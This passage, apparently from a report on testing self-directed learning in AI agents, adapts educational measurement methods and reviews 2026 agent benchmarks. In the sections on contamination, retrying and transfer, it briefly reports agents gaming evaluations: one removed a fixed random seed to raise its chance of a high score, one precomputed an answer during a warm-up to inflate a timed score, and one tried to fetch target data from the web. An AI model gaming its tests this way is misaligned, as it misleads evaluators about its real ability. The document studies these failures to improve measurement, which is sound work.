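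In *microanalysis*, the researcher gives the learner a task and asks short questions at the three points in Zimmerman's cycle. The researcher might ask "Do you have a goal for these problems?" before the task, "How well is this going?" during it, and "Why did you get the fourth one wrong?" afterwards. The researcher then codes or rates the answers. Learners don't have to remember or generalise much, because the questions are about the task in front of them.

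Ruhl and colleagues describe a study of 100 eighth-graders in which microanalytic questions about monitoring best predicted performance on the session's practice problems, while teachers' ratings best predicted scores on a standardised mathematics test. Across studies, microanalysis of metacognition had a pooled correlation of 0.35 with achievement, the highest of any instrument. But the confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.74, so the true correlation could be zero.

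The main drawback is that the questions interrupt the learner and may change what the learner does next. A student who hadn't set a goal may set one when somebody asks about it. With an agent this would spoil the test, because a question such as "How will you know when to stop?" reminds it to make one of the five decisions.

But a tester can copy an agent, which nobody can do with a student. The tester pauses the run, saves the context and files, and puts the questions to a copy, so the original continues without having seen them. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the tester can also continue the original several times from the saved point and count how often the copy's answer turns out to be right. Suppose the copy answers that it will stop reading the specification and try to open an unfamiliar file. If 17 of 20 continuations do this, the answer was a good forecast. It should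 also be more accurate than a guess by someone who has read the log so far, since "it will read the next page" is often right.

This makes microanalysis much more useful for agents than for people. It works less well when the agent is in the middle of something the tester can't copy, such as a conversation with a stranger on a forum. An agent may also correctly predict what it will do but give the wrong reason.

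### Thinking aloud and written reasoning

In a think-aloud study, learners say whatever goes through their minds as they work. Researchers transcribe the recording, divide it into short pieces and code each one. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics*, did this with ten university students solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. They matched the speech to the software's log and joined everything a student said between one action and the next. Then they marked each piece for four kinds of behaviour:

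- *processing information*, such as rereading the question;
- *planning*, which had to involve the ideas in the problem (announcing which box to fill in next didn't count);
- *enacting*, or describing an action just before or after doing it;
- *realising errors*.

Two researchers coded the same 162 pieces separately to see whether they agreed. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

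where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 90% of cases but would agree on 80% by chance, kappa is only 0.5. After two rounds, it was between 0.77 and 1.00 for the four categories.

The students made more mistakes on steps they attempted early in a cycle, while still processing information, than on later steps, as theories of self-regulation predict. The categories are coarse, though. The researchers did not code monitoring separately because it is hard to identify in such short pieces of speech.

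Thinking aloud has a better record than questionnaires, but the evidence is limited. Ruhl and colleagues had too few studies to calculate a pooled correlation between think-aloud scores and achievement. Muncer et al. (2021) pooled 74 results from adolescents and found a correlation of 0.37 between metacognition and mathematics performance, with larger values for on-line measures. But on-line measures don't all measure the same thing. Saraç and Karakelle (2012), in *On-line and off-line assessment of metacognition*, tested 47 fifth-graders and found a negative correlation between two of them, think-aloud scores and how accurately the students rated their own understanding of a text.

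Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this text closely resembles a think-aloud protocol. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) give one reason to be cautious about applying the same coding scheme to it. They took 630 think-aloud utterances from the ten chemistry students and asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next utterance. In the simple condition, the model received only what the student had just said. In the extended condition, it also received the problem, the student's earlier entries and the tutor's feedback.

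The researchers turned each utterance into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the model's version was to what the student had said. On a scale where 1 means an almost identical meaning, the average similarity was 0.16 in the simple condition and 0.19 in the extended one. The model's utterances were also much closer to the preceding material than the students' were, by 0.22 in the simple condition and 0.44 in the extended one. When one student had said little more than "Two atoms", the model gave a formula and a complete solution. It did much the same when a student had only asked for the second hint.

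In a second experiment, the model estimated the probability that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded on about 36% of steps. The model's average estimate was 69% in the simple condition and 83% in the extended one, so more information made it more overconfident. It also hardly distinguished the steps students would get right from those they would get wrong, scoring 0.53 and 0.57 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50 and perfect discrimination scores 1. When the researchers asked for a yes or no instead, the overestimate shrank to 6 and 20 percentage points. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, was also overconfident and too coherent.

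The experiment covered only one subject and ten students, and it used short prompts and an older model, so a better model with more guidance might imitate novices well. It also tested imitation, whereas an agent learning a file format isn't pretending to be a novice chemistry student, and its fluent reasoning might accurately describe a well-organised process. But the results do show that tidy reasoning is weak evidence of learning, because a scheme designed for people would credit GPT-4.1 with plenty of planning when the model was only continuing someone else's sentence.

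The deeper problem is that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The reasoning becomes part of the context and can affect what the agent does next, but so can the rest of the context and the weights. An agent might write that it is moving on because it has mastered checksums when it would have moved on anyway, perhaps because its instructions mention a deadline.

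The tester can investigate this by editing the reasoning. They go back to the point where the agent wrote the sentence, change it to say that checksums are still unclear, and run the agent from there twenty times. They also run it twenty times from the unedited version. If the edit makes the agent usually go back to checksums, its stated judgement was influencing its control of study. If the agent moves on just as often in both sets, the sentence probably made little difference. The edit has to be plausible, since an agent that notices a contradiction may react to that instead. Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning, so testers outside those companies can't do this properly.

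Testers should use the reasoning an agent produces anyway, and not ask it to think aloud when it otherwise wouldn't. Borchers, Zhang and colleagues note that thinking aloud doesn't change the accuracy or order of people's steps in most tasks, apart from puzzles that need a sudden insight. But a language model works from the text in its context, so making it write out a plan can improve how it plans.

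### Trace data

Trace data on students usually come from online courses, which log the pages students open, the passages they highlight and the quizzes they take. Collecting these data doesn't interrupt students or rely on their memory.

A log only contains actions, though, so researchers need a coding scheme to decide what those actions mean. Lyu and Ding (2025), in *Discovering Self-Regulated Learning Patterns in Chatbot-Powered Education Environment*, reproduce one for online courses in which dragging a skill into a list of goals counts as goal setting and rating a learning activity counts as self-evaluation. They point out that such logs are noisy. A student who clicks on a page by accident, or glances at it for two seconds, may be logged as having read it.

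Lyu and Ding developed their own scheme of 16 actions in four phases for coding conversations with chatbots, and applied it to 212 interactions from an English writing task. More than 82% of the actions were part of carrying out the task, and students did little visible planning or reflection. They may have planned very little, or they may have planned in their heads or on paper without telling the chatbot.

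In Ruhl and colleagues' analysis, traces of cognitive strategies had a correlation of 0.28 with achievement (interval 0.14 to 0.42), which leaves more than 90% of the variation in achievement unexplained. Among the instruments for measuring cognitive strategies, traces had the highest correlation and the only one clearly above zero, although the differences between instruments weren't statistically significant. For performance on the task in the study itself, on-line measures as a group had a pooled correlation of only 0.04, with a very wide interval.

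Traces are easier to collect from agents than from people. The harness can record every page the agent opens, every program it runs and every file it changes. It can also record the text in the model's context at each step, whereas a researcher can't tell what a student was thinking at a given moment. The agent must not have access to the logging, and the tester shouldn't confuse the log with the agent's own notes. For example, if the agent writes "tested myself, 9 out of 10" in its notes, that is a self-report, and the trace is the logged record of the agent running the quiz, with its ten answers.

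Interpreting the log remains difficult. Agents rarely click by accident, but their actions have innocent explanations that don't apply to people:

| Logged action | What it might show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and takes a quiz | It is checking its understanding | The standing instructions require a quiz after each chapter |
| It opens a page for the third time | It has noticed a gap in its knowledge | The harness dropped the page from the context |
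| It replaces its plan | The old plan wasn't working | The harness asks for a new plan every hour |
| It switches to another source | The first source was poor | The first website stopped responding |

A good coding scheme classifies an action by considering what came before it and what the agent could have done instead. Self-regulation is visible only when the agent adjusts its approach, so a tester could count it only when a result is followed by a response to that result. For example, the agent might fail a quiz on checksums, then stop reading the specification and write a program to compute some. If the instructions prescribe that response, the tester should credit the harness rather than the agent. Coherence analysis applies the same idea to reading by linking each page a learner opens to later actions that use it.

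Combining what learners say with logs of what they do can make it easier to detect how they regulate their learning. In *Using Large Language Models to Detect Socially Shared Regulation of Collaborative Learning*, Zhang, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) studied 36 high-school students who worked in pairs to build computer models of a moving truck. A remark such as "put that block there" is hard to interpret without knowing which block the student was moving. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to summarise each stretch of conversation and action, and researchers checked and coded every summary. They then trained models to predict the codes. The students' words alone were often enough to detect that a pair was carrying out a step or asking for help. Adding the surrounding conversation and the log helped the models detect planning and reflection.

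An agent that works for a week may produce far more material than anyone can read, so a tester will probably want a language model to do much of the coding. People should first code a sample independently and reach an acceptable kappa, then check the model's codes against theirs. The sample has to include enough rare events, because in a log where only 2% of actions are revisions of a plan, a coder who never marks a revision will be right 98% of the time.

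Even a reliable coding scheme needs to be checked against how much the agent learns, because the correlations from human studies don't carry over to agents. They describe differences between people, so they don't show whether an agent learns more when it quizzes itself more often. To find out, a tester can run the agent on many subjects, code the traces and compare them with how much it learned each time. A tester needs this comparison before treating the number of quizzes as evidence of learning.

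### Which instruments to use

For agents, traces should be the main source of evidence. Microanalysis on copies and edited reasoning can help explain the decisions the traces record.

| Instrument | What it shows in people | What it shows in agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Beliefs and motivation; only a weak guide to behaviour | Mostly what the model has read about good learners | Don't use as evidence of self-direction |
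| Strategy knowledge test | Whether someone recognises a good strategy | The same, but most capable models will probably pass | Use only to explain a failure |
| Structured interview | Which strategies someone can think of | Much the same as a questionnaire | Don't use as evidence of self-direction |
| Microanalysis | Plans and judgements during a task, at the cost of interrupting it | Whether the agent can forecast its next decisions | Use, but question a copy |
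| Think-aloud or written reasoning | Thoughts during the task, as far as people can put them into words | Possible reasons for an action, which may not be the real ones | Use for hypotheses, and test them by editing the reasoning |
| Trace data | What someone did on the computer, with gaps and noise | Nearly everything the agent did and read | Use as the main evidence, with a coding scheme that people have checked |

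## Establishing that the agent has learned something

A test of self-directed learning first has to show that the agent can do something after studying that it couldn't do before. Traces of planning, quizzes and changes of method aren't enough, because an agent can do all of these and still learn nothing. Teachers measure learning by setting one exam before a course and another after it. The same design works for agents with some changes, because an agent's score can rise for reasons that have little to do with learning. The material may have been in the model's training data, the answers may still be in its context, or the agent may have made many attempts and kept the best one.

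### Material the model cannot already know

A model has probably read about every common file format, so an agent that can open such files after a week of study may only have been reminded of what it already knew. Evaluators call it *contamination* when test material appears in a model's training data. The safest remedy is to invent the material. The tester designs a file format, writes its specification, produces a few hundred sample files and keeps all of it private. A company's private records can also work. Documents published after the model's training ended are easier to find, but companies don't always disclose that date, and a new standard often repeats most of an old one.

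A model can guess some of the answers even for an invented format, because many formats begin with a header and end with a checksum. The tester therefore has to measure how much the agent can do without studying. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 tasks with 100 versions in total. It ran an agent without a skill ten times on every version and required it to succeed in no more than half the runs. It also checked that an agent could succeed at least once with a skill written by a person, since a test that nobody can pass can't reveal learning. Half is a generous limit, but in the finished benchmark the agent solved only about 10% of the versions without a skill.

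Web access can reintroduce contamination. On one task in *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, an agent that was supposed to test a stock-trading strategy tried to search the web for the target data, but ByteDance had cut off network access for that task. A tester can't cut off access for an agent that is supposed to find its own sources, but can still keep the test questions and answers offline.

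Self-direction adds another difficulty, because the tester doesn't know in advance what the agent will study. One solution is to invent material on several subjects and prepare a test for each, but then the agent is choosing from a fixed list, which is the arrangement Brookfield warned about. The other is to write the test after the agent has chosen its subject. The tester can still get a "before" score by saving a copy of the model and its files on the first day and testing that copy later, since it won't have changed.

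### Tests before and after study

The whole procedure looks like this:

1. Save the agent and its files before it starts studying.
2. Once the subject is known, write two sets of questions, A and B, that are equally hard and cover the same skills with different files and numbers.
3. Give set A to half of the saved copies and set B to the other half.
4. When the agent has finished studying, copy it again and start the copies in fresh sessions, with the agent's notes but without the conversation in which it studied. Give half of them set A and half set B.
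5. Let the agent do other work for a while, then test new copies with a third set.
6. Give further copies transfer tasks, which need what the agent learned but differ from anything it practised.

As in microanalysis, the tester questions only copies, so the test before study can't give the agent hints about what to learn.

The second set has to be new because an agent can learn the answers to particular questions. In an early version of one EdgeBench task, the agent had to train a simulated walker, and the judge used the same random seed, and so the same episode, every time. One walker scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged about 12 over 100 other episodes. Sometimes what an agent learns does carry over. Zhong and colleagues let each method write a skill after seeing one version of a task, and the skills worked about as well on the other versions. The tester can't know beforehand whether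 a particular agent's learning will carry over.

The fresh session matters because the manual may still be in the agent's context when it finishes studying. It helps to test under four conditions. The scores here are invented:

| Condition | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Before study | 20 |
| After study, in the same session | 70 |
| After study, in a fresh session with the agent's notes | 55 |
| After study, in a fresh session without the notes | 20 |

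This agent gained 50 points and lost 15 of them when the session ended, because it hadn't written everything down. The other 35 points come from its notes. With a frozen model, the last score should match the first. If it is 40, the agent has probably saved something useful outside its notes, such as a script in another folder, or one set of questions is easier than the other.

### Delayed tests and transfer

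Unlike people, a frozen model doesn't forget over a weekend, but an agent's notes can get worse if the agent keeps tidying them. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve them, thirty times in a row, without seeing any task or result. Each model then worked with its own rewritten skills. On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks, the average success rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite and by 14.6 after thirty. On a set of logic questions, average accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, which is what the models scored with no skill.

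They also looked at which of the expert's points disappeared. Each model wrote ten skills of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic, without seeing the expert's version. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the expert's points that appeared in all ten of these skills had survived, but only 23.1% of those that appeared in none. Restoring the lost points that appeared in none recovered most of the lost performance on SkillsBench. So the models mainly discarded what they wouldn't have written themselves. That would include nearly everything about an invented file format, which makes the problem especially serious for a test of learning.

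An agent can lose what it has learned when it rewrites its notes, so the delayed test should follow a period in which it does other jobs and can edit its notes freely. The tester should report how often the agent rewrote them as well as how many days passed.

For the file format, a transfer task might be to repair a damaged file, or to read a new version of the format with two fields swapped. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between tasks in which agents improve programs and models. Seven models each wrote a short list of lessons from their best run on one task, then attempted other tasks of the same type with and without the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score was 0.093 higher with the list, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 0.017 lower. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking constraints and undoing bad changes. Without them, 13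 of its 57 runs scored zero, and with them none did.

Lessons can also transfer badly. Claude Opus 4.7 spent six rounds storing results for reuse, a trick from the earlier task, on a problem where the inputs hardly ever repeated. Gemini transferred a worse lesson, which was to compute an answer during the warm-up and return it during the timed run. This raised its best score on that task by 0.620 without making the computation any faster, so a tester who looked only at the score would think Gemini had learned to write faster code.

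Transfer can make an agent faster as well as more successful. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), a skill from a different task saved time for both of the robot-controlling agents tested, but made only one of them more likely to succeed at the first attempt. In *Self-Harness* (2026), agents edited their own harnesses after failures on one set of tasks and also improved on a held-out set, in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was GLM-5's on AppWorld, from 44.4% to 85.0%. But the procedure accepted an edit only if it did not lower performance on either set, so the held-out tasks helped to select the edits. A third set, not used for selection, would give a cleaner measure of transfer.

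### Normalised gain

Subtracting the first score from the second is unfair to an agent that starts high. An agent that begins at 80 out of 100 can't gain 40 points, however well it learns. *Normalised gain*, a measure familiar in physics education, divides the improvement by the improvement that was possible:

*g* = (after − before) / (maximum − before)

An agent whose score goes from 20 to 60 out of 100 has learned half of what it had left to learn, a gain of 40/80 = 0.5. An agent that goes from 80 to 90 has the same gain, because 10/20 is also 0.5.

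The result depends on what counts as the maximum. In SkillLearnBench, the agent solved 10.17% of the task versions without a skill, 38.83% with the best set of machine-written skills, and 74.50% with skills written by people. If the score with human-written skills is the maximum, the agent achieved 28.66/64.33, or 0.45, of the possible gain. If the maximum is 100%, it achieved 28.66/89.83, or 0.32. Either maximum is reasonable as long as the tester reports which one they used.

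Near the top of the scale, small changes in score produce large changes in normalised gain. On a test of 50 questions, one more correct answer raises a score of 96% to 98%, which is a gain of 0.5, while two fewer lower it to 92%, which is a gain of −1. This is another reason to use material on which the agent's initial score is low, and to publish the raw scores next to the gain.

The score should also reflect what the agent can do. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (Shaposhnikov, Gorinova et al., 2026) compares agents solving tasks with and without a skill. Each solution is marked separately on whether it completed the task and whether it followed the skill's conventions. If only the second mark rises substantially, the agent has changed how it works but may not be able to do anything new.

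### EdgeBench and the learning curve

Two tests show an agent's performance at only two points, and a tester may also want to know how it changed between them. *EdgeBench* follows agents through runs of at least 12 hours. It has 134 tasks in scientific research, software engineering, optimisation, professional office work, mathematical proof and games. The tasks are hard for people too, with experts spending an average of 57 hours on each.

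The agent works in one sealed environment and can submit its work to a judge in another. The judge runs hidden tests and sends back a score or comments. The harness also scores the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result. ByteDance ran five models three times on each task, for a total of about 38,000 hours. After 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 51.3 points out of 100, GPT-5.5 48.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 31.0.

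Progress on a single task is uneven. In one run, an agent had to reproduce the published analysis of a gravitational wave. It submitted 224 versions, only 27 of which noticeably improved on its best score, and that score rose in jumps from 42.8 to 67.0. Averaged over all the tasks, however, the best score so far follows a smooth curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the time the agent has worked, *S*max is the level at which the curve flattens, and *t*mid is the time the agent takes to reach half of *S*max. The exponent *β* determines how sharply the curve rises. Suppose *S*max is 60, *t*mid is 2 hours and *β* is 1. After 2 hours the score is 60/(1 + 1) = 30, and after 12 hours it is 60/(1 + 2/12), or about 51. The agent reaches 20 points after one hour, and each of the next two doublings of the time adds 10. Later doublings add less, and going from 12 hours to 24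 adds only about 4. If *β* were 2, the same agent would score 12 after one hour and about 58 after 12 hours.

ByteDance's researchers explain the shape with a model in which solving one part of a task helps the agent solve others. If *x* is the share solved, the rate of progress is proportional to *x*(1 − *x*). Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to solve. They measure progress against the logarithm of time because they assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching needed.

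The curve fits the averages closely (*R*² of at least 0.997 for each model), and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicts the rest to within about a point. This doesn't confirm the explanation, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points against 0.39. One of them, the Weibull curve, is the kind that independent retrying would produce. The best score so far also can't fall, whether or not the agent is learning. A tester therefore can't tell from the curve's shape whether the agent was learning or just trying again.

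### Learning versus retrying

An agent that learns nothing will still improve its best result if it gets enough attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 47% for six attempts and 88% for twenty. During the development of EdgeBench, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed a fixed random seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Its best score in 311 submissions was 1,501, while its average was 484.

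To separate learning from luck, ByteDance tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks under two conditions, each allowing twelve hours per task. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it started afresh every two hours, and only the best of its six results counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1. Both conditions allowed the same total time, so retrying can't explain the 6.9-point difference.

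But learning may not explain all of the continuous run's advantage, because that run also kept its unfinished work. A bricklayer will build a higher wall in twelve hours than in any of six separate two-hour attempts, even without learning anything about bricklaying.

Li and colleagues used a stricter comparison. They stopped each run near the middle and had two agents continue from the same partly finished solution. One agent kept its memory of the run, while the other started afresh, with its notes and code comments deleted. The researchers compared only the next version each agent produced, because a fresh agent that went on longer might rediscover what the first had learned.

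Memory raised the average scores of six of the seven models by 0.036 to 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kimi K2.7 Code scored 0.013 lower with its memory, mainly because a few incomplete versions scored zero. These differences probably understate what the agents had learned, because the solution also preserves some of it. They also can't be used to rank the models by how well they learn. Claude Opus 4.7 gained the least of the six, perhaps because it could find good solutions without remembering the earlier attempts.

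The amount of text an agent can keep in its context also affects how well it does. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored higher with a context of a million tokens (pieces of words) than with one of 200,000. The difference was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, although both versions could save files. Some of what an agent learns during a run is apparently in its context but not in its notes, so a test in a fresh session would miss it.

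ByteDance also compared how fast successive models learn. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, around 7 points, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across the leading models, the trend is a doubling roughly every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so more frequent submission doesn't fully explain the larger gains.

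Similar first attempts make it less likely that the newer models simply knew more at the start. But a model may still know something useful that it applies only after the judge points out an error. A better programmer will also improve a program faster without learning more from each attempt. The result is good evidence that models are improving faster within a run, but calling this "learning speed" overstates what it shows.

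A more basic limit of EdgeBench as a test of self-direction is that the agent decides only how to work, which puts it at help level 4. People choose the task, supply the materials and build the judge. The harness restarts agents that stop early, so they don't decide when to finish either. An agent could therefore do very well on EdgeBench without knowing what to study if left alone. The benchmark also scores the work in progress and includes no new exam afterwards.

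### Writing lessons and profiting from them

Other benchmarks do set new tasks, and test whether an agent can write down a lesson and use it later. In SkillLearnBench, six models wrote skills using four methods, and Zhong and colleagues gave all the skills to the same agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent did better with skills from any of the four methods than with no skill. In one method, One-Shot, the model writes a skill after seeing the task and one example, without any practice. These skills led to an average success rate of 30.4%. When the models tried out their skills and revised them once, the rate was 31.1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from writing instructions down rather than from practice.

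In a longer trial on office tasks, repeated self-revision made the skills worse after the first round. They kept improving when a teacher model with access to the human-written skills answered questions between rounds. Self-revision without new information seems to fail for much the same reason as the thirty rewrites did.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) reports a similar result for robot skills. Skills that a model wrote after reading the documentation and the simulator's code did about as well as skills it wrote with practice. Those written with practice scored 3.4 points lower, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more, so it may have missed a modest effect of practice. A test of learning needs a control like this. The tester should ask a copy of the agent to write notes on the subject without studying it, and count only the improvement beyond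 what those notes give.

More recent agents do better on the same benchmark. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.5 tests its skills before saving them and records how each one performs. It solved 48.0% of SkillLearnBench with its own skills and 72.0% with human-written ones. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, it scored 46.95% with no skills, 53.42% with its own and 59.67% with human-written ones. Its own skills therefore gave a normalised gain of 0.51, taking the score with human-written skills as the maximum.

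*SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents improve over a series of related tasks. The benchmark has 166 tasks in 20 families, and the tasks in a family share a workflow. An agent starts each family with no skills. After each task, it finds out what it got wrong and gets a fixed prompt to add, change or delete skills before the next one. Of 11 models, six did better than they had without skills, one did the same and four did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 improved most, from 62.65% of tasks completed to 71.08%, or 14 more tasks. GPT 5.3 Codex fell from 52.41% to 46.39%. Several of the other changes were only 0.6 percentage points, or one task.

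Codex used its saved skills in 85% of tasks, more than any other model, but its performance got worse. A trace showing that an agent consulted its notes is therefore poor evidence that the notes helped. Opus 4.6 improved while using its skills in only 46% of tasks. It solved only 51.04% of tasks when given the complete history of its earlier work instead of skills, so its improvement didn't come just from having more text to read.

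Zhao and colleagues conclude that most models can write a skill, and that they differ mainly in whether they can repair a bad one. Once an agent saved a mistaken rule, it often repeated the mistake on the remaining tasks in the family. But the same model wrote and used the skills, so a model could also score low because it wrote good skills and didn't follow them.

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu et al., 2026) separated the ability to write lessons from the ability to use them by pairing different writer models with different user models. With the same users, the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark. Lessons from Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, helped about as much as lessons from Claude Opus 4.6. But a gap of 3.1 points isn't negligible when the gains are small. On SkillsBench, the best writer raised scores by only 3.8 points.

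The models using the skills differed more. On a set of software repairs, Qwen3-235B gained as much as 19.3 points, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained at most 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 at most 2.6. Opus already solved most of the problems that the others struggled with. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve, but on SkillsBench it opened a skill in only 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus. When it did open one, it followed the instructions 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus. It also followed them less closely as it worked.

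A tester can use the same method when an agent studies for a week and its score doesn't rise. They give the agent's notes to another model, and give the agent notes written by an expert. If the other model improves, the agent's notes were good and it failed to use them. If the agent improves only with the expert's notes, it probably didn't write down what it needed. It is harder to interpret a result where the exchanged notes don't help, because notes can suit one model better than another. Li and colleagues found that lessons that helped GLM-5.2 didn't help LongCat-2.0, and that GLM's gains disappeared when it used LongCat's lessons.

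## Testing whether the agent can choose its own learning goals

An agent can learn a lot and still have chosen the wrong thing to learn. Suppose the agent that studied an obscure file format raises its score from 20 to 70. Its gain is the same whether the company handles such files every day or has never received one. Benchmarks like EdgeBench can't measure whether an agent chose well, because people pick the tasks. To test how well an agent chooses its goals, a tester first needs some idea of what a good choice is.

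A good learning goal is within the learner's reach, not yet mastered, and useful for later goals. An agent wastes its week if it studies a format it can already read, or tries to open an encrypted file without the key. The first two criteria depend on what the learner can do now, so a good goal on Monday may be a poor one by Friday. Usefulness depends on which goals come later. Learning how checksums work helps with hundreds of formats, while memorising the order of the fields in one format helps only with that format. The criteria can also conflict, since the quickest thing to learn may not help with any later goal.

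### What people choose to study

For years the main theory was *discrepancy reduction*, which holds that people spend the most time on whatever is furthest from being learned. *The Dynamics of Learning and Allocation of Study Time* (Metcalfe and Kornell, 2003) cites a review in which 35 of 46 experimental conditions fitted this theory. But in nearly all the supporting studies, learners saw one item at a time, so spending longer on a hard word didn't reduce the time available for an easy one. An agent with a week and a few hundred dollars has less left for other goals when it spends more on one.

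Metcalfe and Kornell gave 12 students a similar problem. The students saw English words in groups of three (one easy, one medium and one difficult) and could look up the Spanish translations in any order. They had 5 seconds, 15 seconds or up to a minute for each group. They usually started with the easy word, then moved on to the medium one, which they gave the most time. They spent about twelve times as long on the difficult words with the one-minute limit as with the 5-second limit, but their recall of those words rose only from 1% to 4%.

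In a second experiment, with 12 more students, the researchers set the study times themselves. They gave ten seconds per word to one level of difficulty and one second per word to the other two. Students recalled 32% of all the words when the medium ones got the extra time, 27% when the easy ones did, and 25% when the difficult ones did. Only the difference between 32% and 25% was statistically significant. This is decent evidence against concentrating on the hardest material, but weak evidence for preferring medium words to easy ones.

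Metcalfe and Kornell's *A Region of Proximal Learning model of study time allocation* (2005) turned these findings into rules. Learners skip what they think they know, study the rest from easiest to hardest, and leave an item when they no longer feel they are making progress. The last rule solves a problem with Nelson and Narens's norm of study, which a learner never reaches on an item they can't learn. Undorf and Ackerman's *The puzzle of study time allocation for the most challenging items* found that people spent the most time on items they were moderately confident they would remember and less on those at either extreme, which fits Metcalfe and Kornell's last rule.

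Starting with easy material isn't always best, however. Kornell and Bjork (2007) describe an account in which people pick the hardest items when they have time to master everything, and the easiest unlearned ones when they don't. A tester should therefore tell the agent how much time and money it has, and shouldn't mark it down for starting with something hard if the budget is generous.

### Learning progress

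Researchers who build agents that choose their own goals often use a numerical version of the same idea, called *learning progress*. For a goal *g*,

LP(*g*) = success rate on *g* now − success rate on *g* earlier

If an agent reads 3 out of 10 sample files correctly on Monday and 7 out of 10 on Tuesday, its learning progress is 0.4. A mastered goal stays at 10 out of 10 and an impossible one at 0 out of 10, so both have a learning progress of zero. This one number covers the first two criteria without anyone having to estimate how hard the goal is. Some researchers use the absolute value, so that the agent also returns to goals it is getting worse at. The formula doesn't measure usefulness, so an agent that follows it could keep improving at a useless task.

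People seem to use a signal of this kind. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) let people choose repeatedly among four activities of different difficulty. People's performance and their rate of improvement both influenced their choices.

But the formula gives zero until the first success, even if the learner is getting closer. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a combination lock. Each wrong combination leaves the success rate at zero but also leaves one fewer to try. They propose a measure of *latent* learning progress for such cases:

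LLP = 1 − (sequences tried / possible sequences)

This is the share of the search that remains, and it drops to zero when the learner finds the answer. If nine of 12 possible sequences have failed, it is 0.25.

The researchers had 175 students play a game about brewing potions, then compared several models of how the students chose which potion to work on. A model that combined success rate with latent progress best explained the choices, with 63% of the weight across participants. A model that used ordinary learning progress instead got 12%. The game suits the latent measure because every failure rules out exactly one recipe and a single success identifies the right one. Learning a file format is different, because nobody can count the possible ways to misread it. Still, an agent that keeps failing hasn't necessarily chosen badly. It may be trying something new each time and narrowing the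 problem down, which a tester can check in the logs.

### Agents that estimate their own progress

To calculate learning progress, an agent needs its success rate on every goal, and with thousands of goals it could spend more time testing itself than learning. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a small language model to predict its own success rates. The model played a text game in which a player picks up objects, grows plants and feeds animals. Each goal combined an instruction with a set of available objects, and most combinations were impossible. For example, a player can't grow a lion without water, because the food chain starts with plants, which need water.

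The system repeats three steps:

1. The model reads the goals and predicts its chance of success at each.
2. A program compares these predictions with those of an earlier saved version of the predictor. It usually picks goals in proportion to the size of the change, and sometimes picks at random.
3. The agent attempts the goal, and the result trains both the agent and the predictor.

Because the predictor is a language model, a result on one goal also changes its predictions for similar goals. For example, after the agent learns to grow one plant, the predictor will forecast better results with other plants.

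The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and 0.1% involved growing a carnivore. In 500,000 attempts, the agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goal. No other method did so without help from experts. A version that used groups of goals defined by the researchers learned faster, because it could avoid the impossible goals by avoiding one group. On goals the agent had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately and assumed a success rate of zero for new ones.

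So even a small language model can learn to monitor its progress well enough to guide its practice, at least in a simple world. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from this result to real-world learning. The agent also didn't choose its own goals by the definition used for help levels. It made the predictions, but programmers supplied the list of goals and wrote the rule for choosing among them based on those predictions.

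Agents that set their own goals can also get stuck on a few of them. *Diversity Progress for Goal Selection in Discriminability-Motivated RL* (Lintunen, 2024) calls this collapse a known issue with some earlier approaches. When researchers let language models choose goals freely, most of the models did something very similar.

### The potion experiment

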